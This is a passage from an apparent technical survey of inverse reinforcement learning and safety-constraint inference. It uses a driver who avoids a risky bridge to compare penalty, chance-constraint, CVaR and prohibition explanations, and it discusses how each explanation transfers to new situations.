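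Observing several tasks also helps to distinguish a constraint from a penalty, although the method assumes a constraint from the start. It gives the constraint a separate multiplier in each task, as large as that task requires. A penalty would have the same multiplier on every errand, because an accident is equally bad whether the driver is going to work or to the airport. If a penalty explains her detours, it must be at least 800 for her to take a 40-minute detour and at least 2,000 for a 100-minute one. If she starts crossing once the stakes are high enough, and one penalty fits all her errands, a penalty is the better explanation. If she never crosses, and the smallest penalty that fits keeps rising with the stakes, a constraint becomes more plausible.

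### Asking questions in a useful order

A learner that can choose the situations does not have to wait for an errand on which the explanations predict different behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied this kind of learner with risk-neutral demonstrators, and in 2019 Chen, Wang and others extended Majumdar and colleagues' method so that the learner could ask for further demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues go further by letting the learner design the environment. Their main application is automated financial advice, where a program has to find out how much risk a client will accept.

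In the simpler version, the client makes a single choice. The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost for every outcome with a risk measure that is a weighted average of CVaRs. It sets the probability of each outcome under each action, sees which action the client prefers, and designs the next question. In the longer version, the client acts repeatedly in an environment whose transition probabilities the learner sets, and each candidate also has a discount factor.

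Cheng and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that for any two different candidates there is an environment in which their best choices differ. After each choice the client makes, the learner lowers each candidate's weight according to its regret, which is how much worse the client's choice is than the best one by that candidate's own measure. A single odd choice therefore lowers a candidate's weight without eliminating the candidate, as a cut in Majumdar and colleagues' method would.

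With randomly designed questions, the weights eventually concentrate on the true candidate. In simulations, they concentrated much faster when the questions were chosen to separate the remaining candidates. In the bridge example, most random combinations of danger and detour are useless because the candidates predict the same choice. If a fairly safe bridge can only be avoided by a 500-minute detour, for example, the drivers with CVaR, a penalty and a chance constraint all cross it.

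The learner needs at least four rows of the table to tell the five drivers apart if the list of situations is fixed in advance. If it can choose each situation after getting the answer to the last one, two or three are enough.

1. Ask whether she would cross at $p = 0.005$ with the usual 10-minute detour. If not, she has one of the two prohibitions, and asking about $p = 0$ settles which.
2. If she would, ask about the usual bridge with a detour of 40 minutes. If she refuses, she has a chance constraint.
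3. If she would cross there as well, ask about $p = 0.5$ with a detour of 150 minutes. She crosses if she minimises CVaR and refuses if she has a penalty.

If the five explanations are equally likely at the start, this takes 2.4 questions on average, the fewest possible with yes-or-no questions.

Cheng and colleagues' list of candidate explanations contains only risk attitudes. If a client with a strict prohibition answered their questions, the learner would still settle on one of these attitudes, probably a very cautious one. Even with well-designed questions, a learner can identify a prohibition only if its list includes one.

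Asking people whether they would drive over a bridge where half of all crossings end in an accident puts nobody in danger, but people may not act as they answer. Lazzati and Metelli also put eight standard gambles to their 15 participants, used the answers to work out a utility for each person, and checked how well it explained that person's choices in the five-move game. They measured fit by how far the person's policy fell short of the best possible policy under a given utility. The average shortfall was 22% with people's own utilities, only a little better than the 28% with risk neutrality. Using the same square-root utility for everyone reduced it to 13%.

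Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply their attitude to a single gamble consistently over a series of decisions, and that the square-root curve may suit this game and do worse elsewhere. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. One participant's shortfall was 2% with the utility from the gambles and 25% with the square root. For three others, a risk-averse, a risk-neutral and a risk-seeking curve all fitted to within about 1%, so their play gave almost no evidence of whether they were averse to risk. For the driver, it is safest to use questions to find out which situations would be revealing, then look for real trips that come close to them.

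## Scoring the explanations against each other

Suppose the learner has seen the driver on many ordinary mornings and a few revealing ones, and one or two of her choices look like mistakes. It can compare the explanations as follows.

1. List the explanations, including mixtures of them, and give each unknown parameter a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what the learner expects before it sees the data.
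2. Use the same model of mistakes for every explanation.
3. Set aside whole situations, such as every morning after the flood, and fit each explanation to the rest.
4. Compare the probabilities that the fitted explanations give to the choices set aside.
5. For the final odds, use all the data, and average each explanation's fit over its prior instead of taking its best fit.

The second step rules out some of the usual likelihoods. In the model that Scobee and Sastry use, one absent-minded crossing would eliminate prohibition as an explanation but hardly count against a penalty. A simple alternative is to assume that the driver takes the wrong route on 5% of mornings, whichever explanation is true.

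### What one choice is worth

By Bayes' rule, each choice multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by the ratio of the choice's probability under the first to its probability under the second. With a 5% error rate, an explanation assigns probability 0.95 to the route it predicts and 0.05 to the other.

| Observed choices | Probability under A | Probability under B | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
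| Ten that both predict | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| One that only A predicts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Two that only A predicts | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 361 |

If the odds start even, one separating choice raises the probability of A to 95%, and two raise it to 99.7%. A single crossing of the usual bridge therefore doesn't disprove a prohibition. A learner who thought a prohibition 19 times as likely as an explanation that predicted the crossing would now consider the two equally likely.

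The ten choices that both explanations predict still have a use, because they show how often the driver makes mistakes.

The factor of 361 assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she hasn't heard about the new barrier, she will wrongly refuse the bridge on both mornings for the same reason, and the second refusal will add little evidence to the first. Observing her in two different revealing situations therefore gives better evidence than observing her in the same one twice.

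### Testing on whole situations

A model that has memorised the recorded trips will do well at predicting random moments held out from them, because the moments just before and after are nearly identical. Singh and colleagues used a better test, a separate minute of driving, but the leading car chose from the same manoeuvres with the same probabilities as in training.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, gives an extreme example of rewards that fit behaviour perfectly without explaining it. The learner sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. If a driver takes the detour on 95% of mornings and the bridge on the rest, the rewards are −0.05 for the detour and −3.0 for the bridge. These rewards reproduce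 her behaviour exactly, but they don't depend on the length of the detour, so the learner would still predict that she takes it 95% of the time after a flood made it an hour longer.

### Paying for flexibility

Suppose a long record shows that the driver refuses to cross the bridge at its usual accident probability of 0.05 but crosses when the probability falls to 0.005. The detour takes 10 minutes in both cases, and the learner has set aside data from a morning when it took 40 minutes.

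If she has a chance constraint, her tolerance is at least 0.005 and below 0.05. Every such tolerance forbids the usual bridge, so the probability that she crosses it on the morning set aside is 0.05. If she has a penalty, the record shows that it is between 200 and 2,000 minutes. She crosses with probability 0.95 if the penalty is below 800 minutes and 0.05 otherwise. Under a prior that gives each doubling of the penalty the same probability, there is about a 60% chance that it is below 800. The probability of a crossing is then $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$.

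If she crosses, the odds shift towards the penalty by a factor of about 12. If she refuses, they shift towards the chance constraint by a factor of only 2.3, because many penalties would also make her refuse. The full factor of 19 applies only when both explanations make definite predictions.

This averaging gives the marginal likelihood of the data $D$ under an explanation $E$ with parameters $\theta$:

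$$P(D \mid E) = \int P(D \mid \theta, E)\, P(\theta \mid E)\, d\theta$$

An explanation that could have fit either choice has to divide its probability between them. Comparing only the best fits would ignore this. The refusal would then favor neither a penalty nor a chance constraint, because a penalty of 1,000 accounts for it as well as any chance constraint does.

### The prior on the tolerance

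A prohibition on accidents is a chance constraint with a tolerance of zero, so a chance constraint with the best-fitting tolerance always fits the demonstrations at least as well as the prohibition. How much the learner should penalize the chance constraint for this flexibility depends on its prior over tolerances. The table gives the odds of a chance constraint against a prohibition on accidents, starting from even odds. In every case the driver first takes ten detours at the usual bridge. The later columns add choices at an accident probability of 0.005.

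| Prior on the tolerance | Ten detours | Then one refusal | Or one crossing | Or two crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 136 | 1 to 1.2 | 16 to 1 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 14 | 8.6 to 1 | 160 to 1 |
| Equal weight on each power of ten from one in a million to 1 | 1 to 1.3 | 1 to 1.6 | 3.8 to 1 | 61 to 1 |

The first prior gives only 5% of its probability to tolerances that forbid the usual bridge, so ten detours favour a prohibition by 20 to 1. A hundred detours would give the same odds, because they too would rule out only tolerances of 0.05 or more. Under the third prior, even a refusal of the much safer bridge is weak evidence for a prohibition, because much of that prior's probability is on tolerances small enough to forbid that bridge too. Two crossings favour the chance constraint under all three priors.

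If the learner has data on other drivers, their tolerances would make a better prior than any of these. The likelihood is highest at the strictest tolerance that fits, but averaging over a prior leaves some probability on looser tolerances.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) shows how a program can infer both whether a constraint exists and how serious it is. Each feature of the environment, such as "inside the red region", has a yes-or-no flag and a penalty weight that applies only if the flag is on. At each step the program flips one flag or slightly changes one weight. It always keeps a change that makes the data at least as probable, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. In one test, the penalty was 10 points for entering an orange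 region and 100 for entering a red one.

A learner could infer little about this difference in severity from plain demonstrations of avoidance, because a careful demonstrator enters neither region. Papadimitriou and Brown instead use demonstrations that a person has sorted into good, bad and very bad, together with that person's estimate of the size of the gaps between the groups. They also assume the learner knows the task reward.

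All their constraints are finite penalties, so the flag distinguishes a penalty from no penalty and cannot identify a prohibition. But the same kind of search could use a label with more values, such as "penalty", "chance constraint" and "CVaR". With suitable priors, the share of search steps at each value would estimate the probability of that explanation.

### Pessimism and risk aversion

The odds above assume that the driver knows how dangerous the bridge is. But a risk-neutral driver who thinks that one crossing in four ends in an accident values the crossing at 25 minutes, the same as a well-informed driver with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. More generally, if one distribution in a risk envelope is the worst for every option, a risk-neutral driver who believes that distribution makes the same choices as a driver with that envelope.

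A learner that assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct will therefore overestimate a pessimist's risk aversion and underestimate an optimist's. It will misestimate tolerances in a similar way. For example, a driver who would accept an accident probability of 0.3 will refuse to cross the bridge if she believes the probability is 0.4. If the true probability is 0.05, the learner will infer that her tolerance is below 0.05.

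Rawat and Rust explain the general difficulty by counting unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it contain 321 by their count. Economists often address this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that methods which learn directly from observed transitions, without a model of the environment, make it implicitly.

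A learner that knows the reward can sometimes infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. The researchers could set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they restricted the form of the beliefs. Tennis also helps because a game has only two results, so every player who prefers winning should maximise the probability of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. The driver's choices affect her travel time as well as her chance of an accident, and the learner doesn't know how bad she thinks an accident is.

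The learner can also separate beliefs from risk aversion by swapping the outcomes, as Ellsberg did with his urns. Suppose a driverless test car crosses the bridge, and the driver is offered two bets on it. She owes 100 minutes of chores if the car has an accident in the first bet, or if it doesn't in the second. For each bet, the learner asks how many minutes of chores the driver would accept for certain instead.

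| Driver | Owes if accident | Owes if no accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, knows $p = 0.05$ | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Risk-neutral, believes $p = 0.25$ | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, knows $p = 0.05$ | 25 | 100 | 125 |

Exactly one of the two bets costs her 100 minutes, so a risk-neutral driver's answers add up to 100 whatever she believes. For a coherent risk measure, subadditivity and translation invariance give

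$$\rho(Z) + \rho(100 - Z) \ge \rho(100) = 100$$

A total above 100 is therefore evidence against simple pessimism. It could also come from an ambiguity-averse driver, who doesn't know the probability and prepares for the worst. If the learner tells her the true probability and she believes it, the ambiguity-averse driver will value the first bet at 5 minutes, while a driver who minimises CVaR will still value it at 25.

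### A misjudged noise level

If the driver makes mistakes on 20% of mornings, one separating choice should multiply the odds by 4 and two should multiply them by 16. A learner that assumes 5% multiplies them by 19 and 361 instead, so it becomes too confident in whichever explanation her choices favour. It will also reject a real prohibition after too few lapses. A learner that assumes too many mistakes will be too uncertain, and may dismiss deliberate crossings as lapses.

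In the noisily optimal model, the assumed noise level also affects the size of the inferred aversion. Suppose the driver takes the 10-minute detour on 88% of mornings. At $\beta = 1$ per minute, crossing must be 2 minutes worse than the detour, which implies a penalty of 240. With more noise, at $\beta = 0.2$, it must be 10 minutes worse, which implies a penalty of 400. Overestimating her noise therefore inflates the penalty if she avoids the bridge on more than half of mornings.

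*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. But here the learner has already fixed how much each minute reduces the reward, so the whole error goes into the estimated penalty.

Rewards can also be inferred without a noise model. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and it keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. If the driver's route is never more than 3 minutes worse than the best one, her 10-minute detour shows that crossing counts as at least 7 minutes, so her penalty is at least 140 instead of 200. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which this method comes arbitrarily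 close to the right answer, while a maximum-entropy method with preset noise levels stays wrong by a fixed amount. However, a limit set too low can exclude the true reward.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong rewards

The learner's model of the environment may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that an error of any size in the assumed transition probabilities or discount factor can produce a difference of at least 0.5, at which two rewards have almost nothing in common.

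In the bridge example, suppose the learner has correctly inferred that a crossing is worth −5 on average, and believes that $p = 0.05$. A reward of 0 for a safe crossing and −100 for an accident fits. So does a bizarre reward of +500 for a safe crossing and −9,600 for an accident. If the true probability is 0.06, a crossing is worth −6 under the first reward and −106 under the second.

The theorem applies when the learner allows every reward. A learner that fixes the reward for a safe crossing at 0 cannot choose the second reward, and a 20% error in $p$ then causes an error of about the same size in the penalty. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way, but warn that the true reward must be among those allowed. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they say the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

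The direction of the bias from an error in the task reward is easier to predict. The learner overstates the driver's aversion to the bridge if the task reward omits something pleasant about the detour, and understates it if the omission is something pleasant about the bridge, such as the view. Even a small error can mislead the learner. Crossing counts as 5 minutes and the detour as 10, so a risk-neutral driver would avoid the bridge if a bakery on the detour were worth 6 minutes to her.

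If visiting the bakery is worth more to her than the extra 10 minutes the detour takes, her preference for the bakery is easy to confuse with a prohibition on the bridge, because she would take the detour even if the bridge were perfectly safe. We can distinguish the two if the bakery closes, or if the detour becomes so long that visiting the bakery is no longer worth the extra time.

### Rules and risk attitudes together

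A driver may also have both a rule and a risk attitude. Suppose she tolerates an accident probability of up to 0.01 and, within that limit, minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. She refuses a 0.05 risk even when the detour takes 40 minutes, because her rule forbids it. A learner that fits only CVaR infers that $\alpha$ is below 0.125. She also refuses a 0.005 risk when the detour takes 1 minute, because she treats the crossing as equivalent to 2.5 minutes. A learner that fits only a chance constraint infers that her tolerance is below 0.005. Both estimates are too strict because each learner fits a single explanation to refusals that have two different causes.

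The mixture produces a pattern of choices that neither explanation produces alone. When the accident probability is below 0.01, the longest detour the driver will take to avoid the bridge grows in proportion to the risk, and above 0.01 she never crosses. The learner can therefore add the mixture to its list of explanations. The marginal likelihood penalizes the mixture for having two parameters, so the mixture will score highest only if the driver's choices show both parts of the pattern.

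### Goals and decision procedures

All these comparisons assume that the driver is trying to get what she wants and is reasonably good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. So a driver who always takes the safest road may be a good planner who wants to avoid accidents or a very bad planner who wants to have them.

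Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the second story. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing the reward and having the planner minimise it instead of maximising it adds only a few instructions. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and the planner just lists her actions. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is probably much longer.

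Demonstrations in more environments don't resolve the ambiguity either. It remains even when the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

In every environment, a driver who minimises CVaR acts like someone who minimises average cost but calculates it with overly pessimistic probabilities. Observing more of her driving therefore can't show whether her caution is a risk preference or a systematic error. A learner that only has to predict her driving doesn't need to know, because both descriptions give the same predictions.

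Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's goals or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. Different assumptions let the learner tell different explanations apart. If it assumes that the driver usually chooses the route that is better by her own standards, it can reject the idea that she wants accidents. If it assumes that she knows the true probabilities and treats her attitude to risk as a preference, it can attribute the remaining caution to that attitude.

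How the demonstrator decides is also evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player who either wants to win Bob's money or wants to lose to him because she is attracted to him. In one hand, both motives lead her to call. If she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she seems to want the money. If she works it out from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low, she seems to want to lose. Similarly, a demonstrator that estimates each road's accident probability decides differently from one that looks up a list of forbidden roads. Using this evidence requires access to the decision procedure and confidence about what its parts mean.

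### The cautious driver reconsidered

A limited search of preprints found no study that fits both a risk model and a constraint model to the same demonstrations. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) tests its methods on the grid world that Scobee and Sastry used for prohibitions, but replaces the prohibitions with penalties of 50.

Singh and colleagues' driving experiment would be a good place to start. They attribute participant 2's gap of about 25 metres to risk aversion, but a rule such as "never get closer than 15 metres" might also explain it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) cites keeping an appropriate distance from other cars as an example of a constraint that drivers with different goals might share.

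The published comparison couldn't test this, because the only alternative it included was a risk-neutral model. Neither model could represent a preferred gap. Both penalised closeness only within 2.5 metres, roughly the distance at which the cars collide, and beyond that they treated a larger gap as worse. In either model, only the danger of what the leader might do next could justify staying 25 metres back. So it is not surprising that the model with adjustable probabilities did better for this person, or that it gave braking a probability of at least 0.5.

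Three of the risk-sensitive model's four largest errors for participant 2 are what we would expect from a driver who keeps a minimum distance. In one, the participant accelerated more strongly than predicted to close a wide gap. In the other two, the participant braked about 1.5 seconds later than predicted. Danger matters little to such a driver until the gap approaches the limit. The fourth error doesn't fit this explanation, because the participant slowed down more than predicted when already six car lengths back. Singh and colleagues attribute the errors to overfitting and too little data, and they may still be right.

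They have released their data and code, so anyone could fit a minimum-distance model to the training minute with the same noise model and compare its predictive likelihood with theirs on the test minute. But a good score would show only that the rule describes driving behind this particular leader. To find out why the participant stays back, the experimenter would have to change the situation. The table shows what a participant who currently keeps a wide gap should do under each explanation, assuming that explanation is the only reason for the gap.

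| Change | Risk aversion | Mistaken belief about braking | Chance constraint on collisions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell participants the true braking probability | no change | closes up | closes up only if it is within the tolerance | no change |
| Make braking much rarer, and tell them | closes up | closes up | closes up once the risk is within the tolerance | no change |
| Pay much more for following closely | closes up | closes up | no change | no change |

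The first column assumes that the risk-averse participant had already learned the true probability during practice, and the last two columns assume that the participant is already as close to the danger as the rule allows.

The experimenter could also choose the leader's manoeuvres instead of drawing them at random. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this to find the edges of a risk envelope faster, because many random demonstrations don't narrow it. In one of its examples, the 10th and 29th demonstrations narrowed the envelope, while the 31st and 47th left it unchanged. To test whether participants follow a minimum-distance rule, the experimenter would have to choose manoeuvres for which the envelope and the rule predict different behaviour, such as a long stretch in which participants know that the leader cannot brake.

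## What each explanation makes an agent do in new situations

Few demonstrators will complete experiments like these, so engineers will often train an agent on an unconfirmed explanation. This does no harm on the driver's ordinary mornings, because every explanation that fits her trips produces the same detours. The choice of explanation matters when the stakes are higher, the roads are more dangerous or the vehicle is different.

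### Larger rewards

The shortest-path example from Liu and colleagues shows how small a change can be enough. The demonstrator takes a route that earns 9 instead of a shorter one that earns 10, and either a prohibition or a penalty slightly above 1 on a state along the short route would explain this. Call the penalty $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is any positive number, and suppose that in a new environment the longer route earns only $9-2\eta$. An agent with the prohibition still takes the longer route. For an agent with the penalty, the short route is worth

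$$10 - (1+\eta) = 9-\eta$$

which is more than $9-2\eta$, so this agent enters the state.

With a penalty of 1.1, the agent switches to the dangerous route if the longer route's reward falls by just 0.2. With a penalty of 5, it switches only when the longer route earns less than 5. But the demonstrations show only that the penalty is at least 1, and a learner that prefers the smallest correction that works will choose one just above that.

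The example doesn't show which agent is right. If the demonstrator disliked the state by 1.1 points, she would take the short route in the new environment, and the agent with the prohibition would give up reward that she would have kept. Liu and colleagues say the two explanations have different inductive biases, which are assumptions about how to extend observed behaviour to new cases.

### Correcting the reward or inferring a constraint

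Penalties are still appealing because they are easier to fit than constraints. Constraint inference usually involves three nested searches: for a cost function, for the multiplier that enforces the constraint, and for the best policy given both. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the multiplier search is unnecessary. If the learner can scale its cost function freely, multiplying by another number adds nothing, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can find the combined penalty directly.

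Hugessen and colleagues compared this simpler approach with the classifier method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* on five simulated robots. With a few changes to stabilise training, the simpler approach earned significantly more reward before the first violation and, on most measures, violated the constraint significantly less often. However, its results varied a lot between runs, and the two implementations trained their policies with different algorithms. The researchers conclude that ordinary reward inference can compete with constraint inference, not that it is always better.

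Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the agent moves to a new environment. In the simpler approach, which they call inverse reward correction, the learner adds a term to the known reward until the demonstrated behaviour becomes optimal. Their upper bound on the samples this needs is lower than their bound for constraint inference by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. That factor is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, although a gap between upper bounds may overstate the gap in practice. Constraint inference needs the extra samples to estimate which actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's own, because it has to forbid those actions.

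The correction transferred badly. Yue and colleagues trained agents in four small grid worlds where 5% of moves were random and the goal was worth 1, then moved them to worlds where 10% were random and the goal was worth between 2 and 15. Agents with the transferred correction entered forbidden cells, as one would expect when a penalty stays the same size while the goal becomes up to 15 times as valuable. Agents with the inferred constraint learned to avoid those cells and earned about as much as the expert. The expert always obeyed a strict constraint, so the experiment could not reveal the opposite error, in which an agent keeps refusing something the demonstrator would now accept.

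The guarantee that Yue and colleagues prove for inferred constraints covers only actions that are both forbidden and tempting in the old and new environments, and it requires a budget of zero. With a positive budget, an agent may visit any state as long as its average cost stays within that budget, so a change in the transition probabilities can make a dangerous action permissible. Even then, the inferred costs transfer better than a correction does when only the task reward changes.

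Hugessen and colleagues nevertheless see no loss of transferability in their approach. They disagree with Yue and colleagues less than it seems, because the two groups would transfer different things. Yue and colleagues' agent keeps the learned correction at its original size, whereas Hugessen and colleagues would use the learned penalty as the cost function of a constraint and search for a new multiplier in the new environment.

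Suppose the learner has explained the driver's detours by a penalty of 500 minutes for an accident. An agent that keeps this penalty crosses the bridge when the detour takes 40 minutes. Another agent could keep only the information that accidents are bad, and limit their expected number to zero, as her detours imply. Its multiplier would have to raise the penalty above 800 minutes, and it would stay off the bridge. Searching for a new multiplier therefore amounts to deciding that the driver has a constraint. If an accident is really as bad to her as 500 extra minutes of driving, the agent that keeps the original penalty is right.

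*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that a learner has to model safety separately, as an explicit constraint, for its rewards to transfer efficiently to new tasks. Liu and colleagues question whether it is practical to learn a penalty and convert it into a constraint afterwards. Separating the constraint from the learned reward requires the right multiplier, and finding it may be no easier than inferring the constraint directly.

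Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, attempt this separation without knowing the task reward. Their learner infers one overall reward and attributes as much of it as possible to the task, using features that the engineers have marked as relevant. It treats the remainder as a cost. On a new task, no step may have a higher cost than the highest for any step in the demonstrations.

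In one test, a simulated robot learned from 32 demonstrations to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees, and then had to carry other objects. Across three simulated tasks, Jang and colleagues report success rates in new scenarios up to 72% higher than those of the next best method. But what counts as a constraint depends on which features the engineers choose. If they leave out the bakery on the detour, the driver's liking for it becomes part of the inferred penalty for using the bridge.

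### Different probabilities

A penalty can apply to an accident or to using the bridge, and the choice affects behavior only when the danger changes. To explain the usual detours, the learner could count an accident as 500 minutes or add 20 minutes for driving onto the bridge. At the usual level of danger, a crossing counts as 25 minutes either way.

Suppose that ice raises the accident probability from 0.05 to 0.2 and that the detour takes 60 minutes. The agent with the accident penalty counts the crossing as $0.2 \times 500 = 100$ minutes and takes the detour. An agent that minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ also counts it as 100 minutes and takes the detour. The agent with the bridge charge counts it as only $0.2 \times 100 + 20 = 40$ minutes, so it crosses the icy bridge. If a barrier makes accidents very rare instead, this agent still counts the crossing as more than 20 minutes and needlessly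 takes the usual 10-minute detour.

An agent with a chance constraint needs accurate estimates of probabilities near its limit. With a tolerance of 0.01, it refuses a bridge with an accident probability of 0.012, but crosses if it wrongly estimates that probability at 0.009. The same error hardly affects the CVaR agent, which counts the crossing as 4.5 minutes instead of 6. A prohibition on the bridge needs no estimate, so it is useful where nobody can measure the danger.

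### Different vehicles

A lorry driver is on a road that ends at a closed gate. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the lorry by 4 metres per second every second, he needs 50 metres to stop. He is therefore never within 50 metres of the gate at that speed. We cannot tell from his driving whether a rule forbids driving that fast so close to the gate or whether he only wants to avoid hitting it.

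*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens generally. The paper distinguishes the failure set, which contains the states where failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube. The tube contains every state from which failure is unavoidable if disturbances such as wind are as bad as possible.

A demonstrator who must never fail also has to stay out of the tube, and one who stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. The two constraints therefore have the same optimal policies, so we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which one the demonstrator follows. Qadri and colleagues also prove that constraint inference recovers exactly the tube if the optimisation is perfect and the demonstrator visits each state outside it at least some of the time.

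The bridge example fits this account because no way of steering guarantees a safe crossing. A driver who forbids accidents therefore treats the whole bridge as part of the tube, and she behaves as if using it were prohibited. If a barrier makes the bridge perfectly safe, the bridge is no longer in the tube, but the learned constraint still forbids it.

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two versions of a car that had to steer around a round obstacle. One could change speed and direction about twice as quickly as the other. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each version, with different starting points and goals, and calculated the true tubes separately. The learned constraints resembled the tubes. For the more agile car, the tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that experiments with agile systems have led researchers to think their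 methods recover the failure set.

Transferring a constraint between vehicles can therefore go wrong. A sports car that brakes twice as hard as the lorry needs 25 metres to stop from the same speed, rather than 50. If it is given the lorry's constraint, it slows down 25 metres too early, and in a more crowded place it might have no permitted route.

Applying the sports car's constraint to the lorry is riskier if the agent checks only its present state. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the gate, the lorry satisfies the constraint but will still crash. An agent that plans ahead avoids this because it predicts that it would soon enter a forbidden state.

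Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. For the lorry and the sports car, this would shrink the forbidden zone at 20 metres per second from 50 metres to 25. More agile vehicles would shrink it further towards the gate. Qadri and colleagues leave testing this idea to future work. They also mention the option of learning constraints on features that do not depend on the vehicle's dynamics.

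### Staying within what demonstrators have done

An agent can also avoid choosing between explanations by staying close to behaviour known to be safe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* presents CoCoRL, a method for doing this without the demonstrators' rewards or a model of the environment. CoCoRL assumes that every demonstrator obeys the same constraints and that each constraint limits the average total of some known features, such as time spent above the speed limit.

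Suppose one driver spends an average of 2 minutes per trip above the speed limit and another spends 6. If both are obeying the same cap on this average, an agent that averages 4 minutes must be obeying it too, even if the cap is unknown. With several features, CoCoRL permits any policy whose averages match some mixture of the demonstrated policies. The agent then looks for the permitted policy with the highest reward on its new task. Without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because any policy outside the permitted set would break some constraint that the demonstrators could have been obeying.

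The main test of CoCoRL used a simulated four-way intersection. In one version, the demonstrations included only left and right turns, and the agent had to go straight. In another, the demonstrations took place among defensive drivers, and the agent had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL's agents stayed safe in both versions, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards.

Agents that had learned a penalty by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, and crashes also lowered their task reward. But they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. They did so much more often when the learned penalty was combined with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The same work proves that there may be no single penalty that explains how people behave in two tasks under the same constraint, even when the learner knows the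 reward for each task.

CoCoRL achieves this safety by being very conservative. With few demonstrations, the safe set was small and the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The agent then used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and received no reward. An agent that learned this way from the bridge driver's detours would have no evidence that crossing was ever acceptable, so it would never cross, whatever her reason for avoiding the bridge.

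### Matching averages and missing disasters

CoCoRL's guarantee covers limits on averages, but not limits on single trips. Suppose the driver accepts an accident probability of at most 0.01 on any trip, and the learner has seen errands with accident probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. If accident probability is the only feature, the safe set includes a policy that crosses the bridge one morning in ten, with an accident probability of 0.05, and takes trips with a probability of 0.001 on the other mornings. The policy's average accident probability is 0.0059, which lies between the two demonstrated values, but the driver would refuse each crossing because 0.05 exceeds the limit for a single trip.

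Copying behaviour directly can cause a similar problem. Many imitation methods train an agent to visit each state and take each action about as often as the demonstrator does. Suppose a route has two junctions, each offering a rough track that adds 10 minutes. The demonstrator takes exactly one of the tracks on every trip, choosing each equally often, so she always loses 10 minutes. A copy that independently takes each track half the time uses them as often as she does and also loses 10 minutes on average. But it takes both tracks on a quarter of its trips and loses 20 minutes, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ is 20 minutes, compared with 10 for the demonstrator.

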